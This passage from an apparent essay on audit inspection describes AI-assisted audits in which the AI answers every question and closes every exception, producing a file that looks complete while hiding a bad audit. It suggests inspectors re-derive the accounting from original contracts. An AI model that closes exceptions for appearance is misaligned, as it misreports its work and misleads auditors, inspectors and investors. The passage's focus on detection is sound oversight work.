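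Even so, inspection helps hold the partner accountable, because it can expose a bad audit before a company collapses. To find one, inspectors have to do more than read the audit file, since a closed loop leaves a file in which the AI has answered every question and closed every exception. They could choose a few of those exceptions, go back to the original contracts and work out the accounting themselves.
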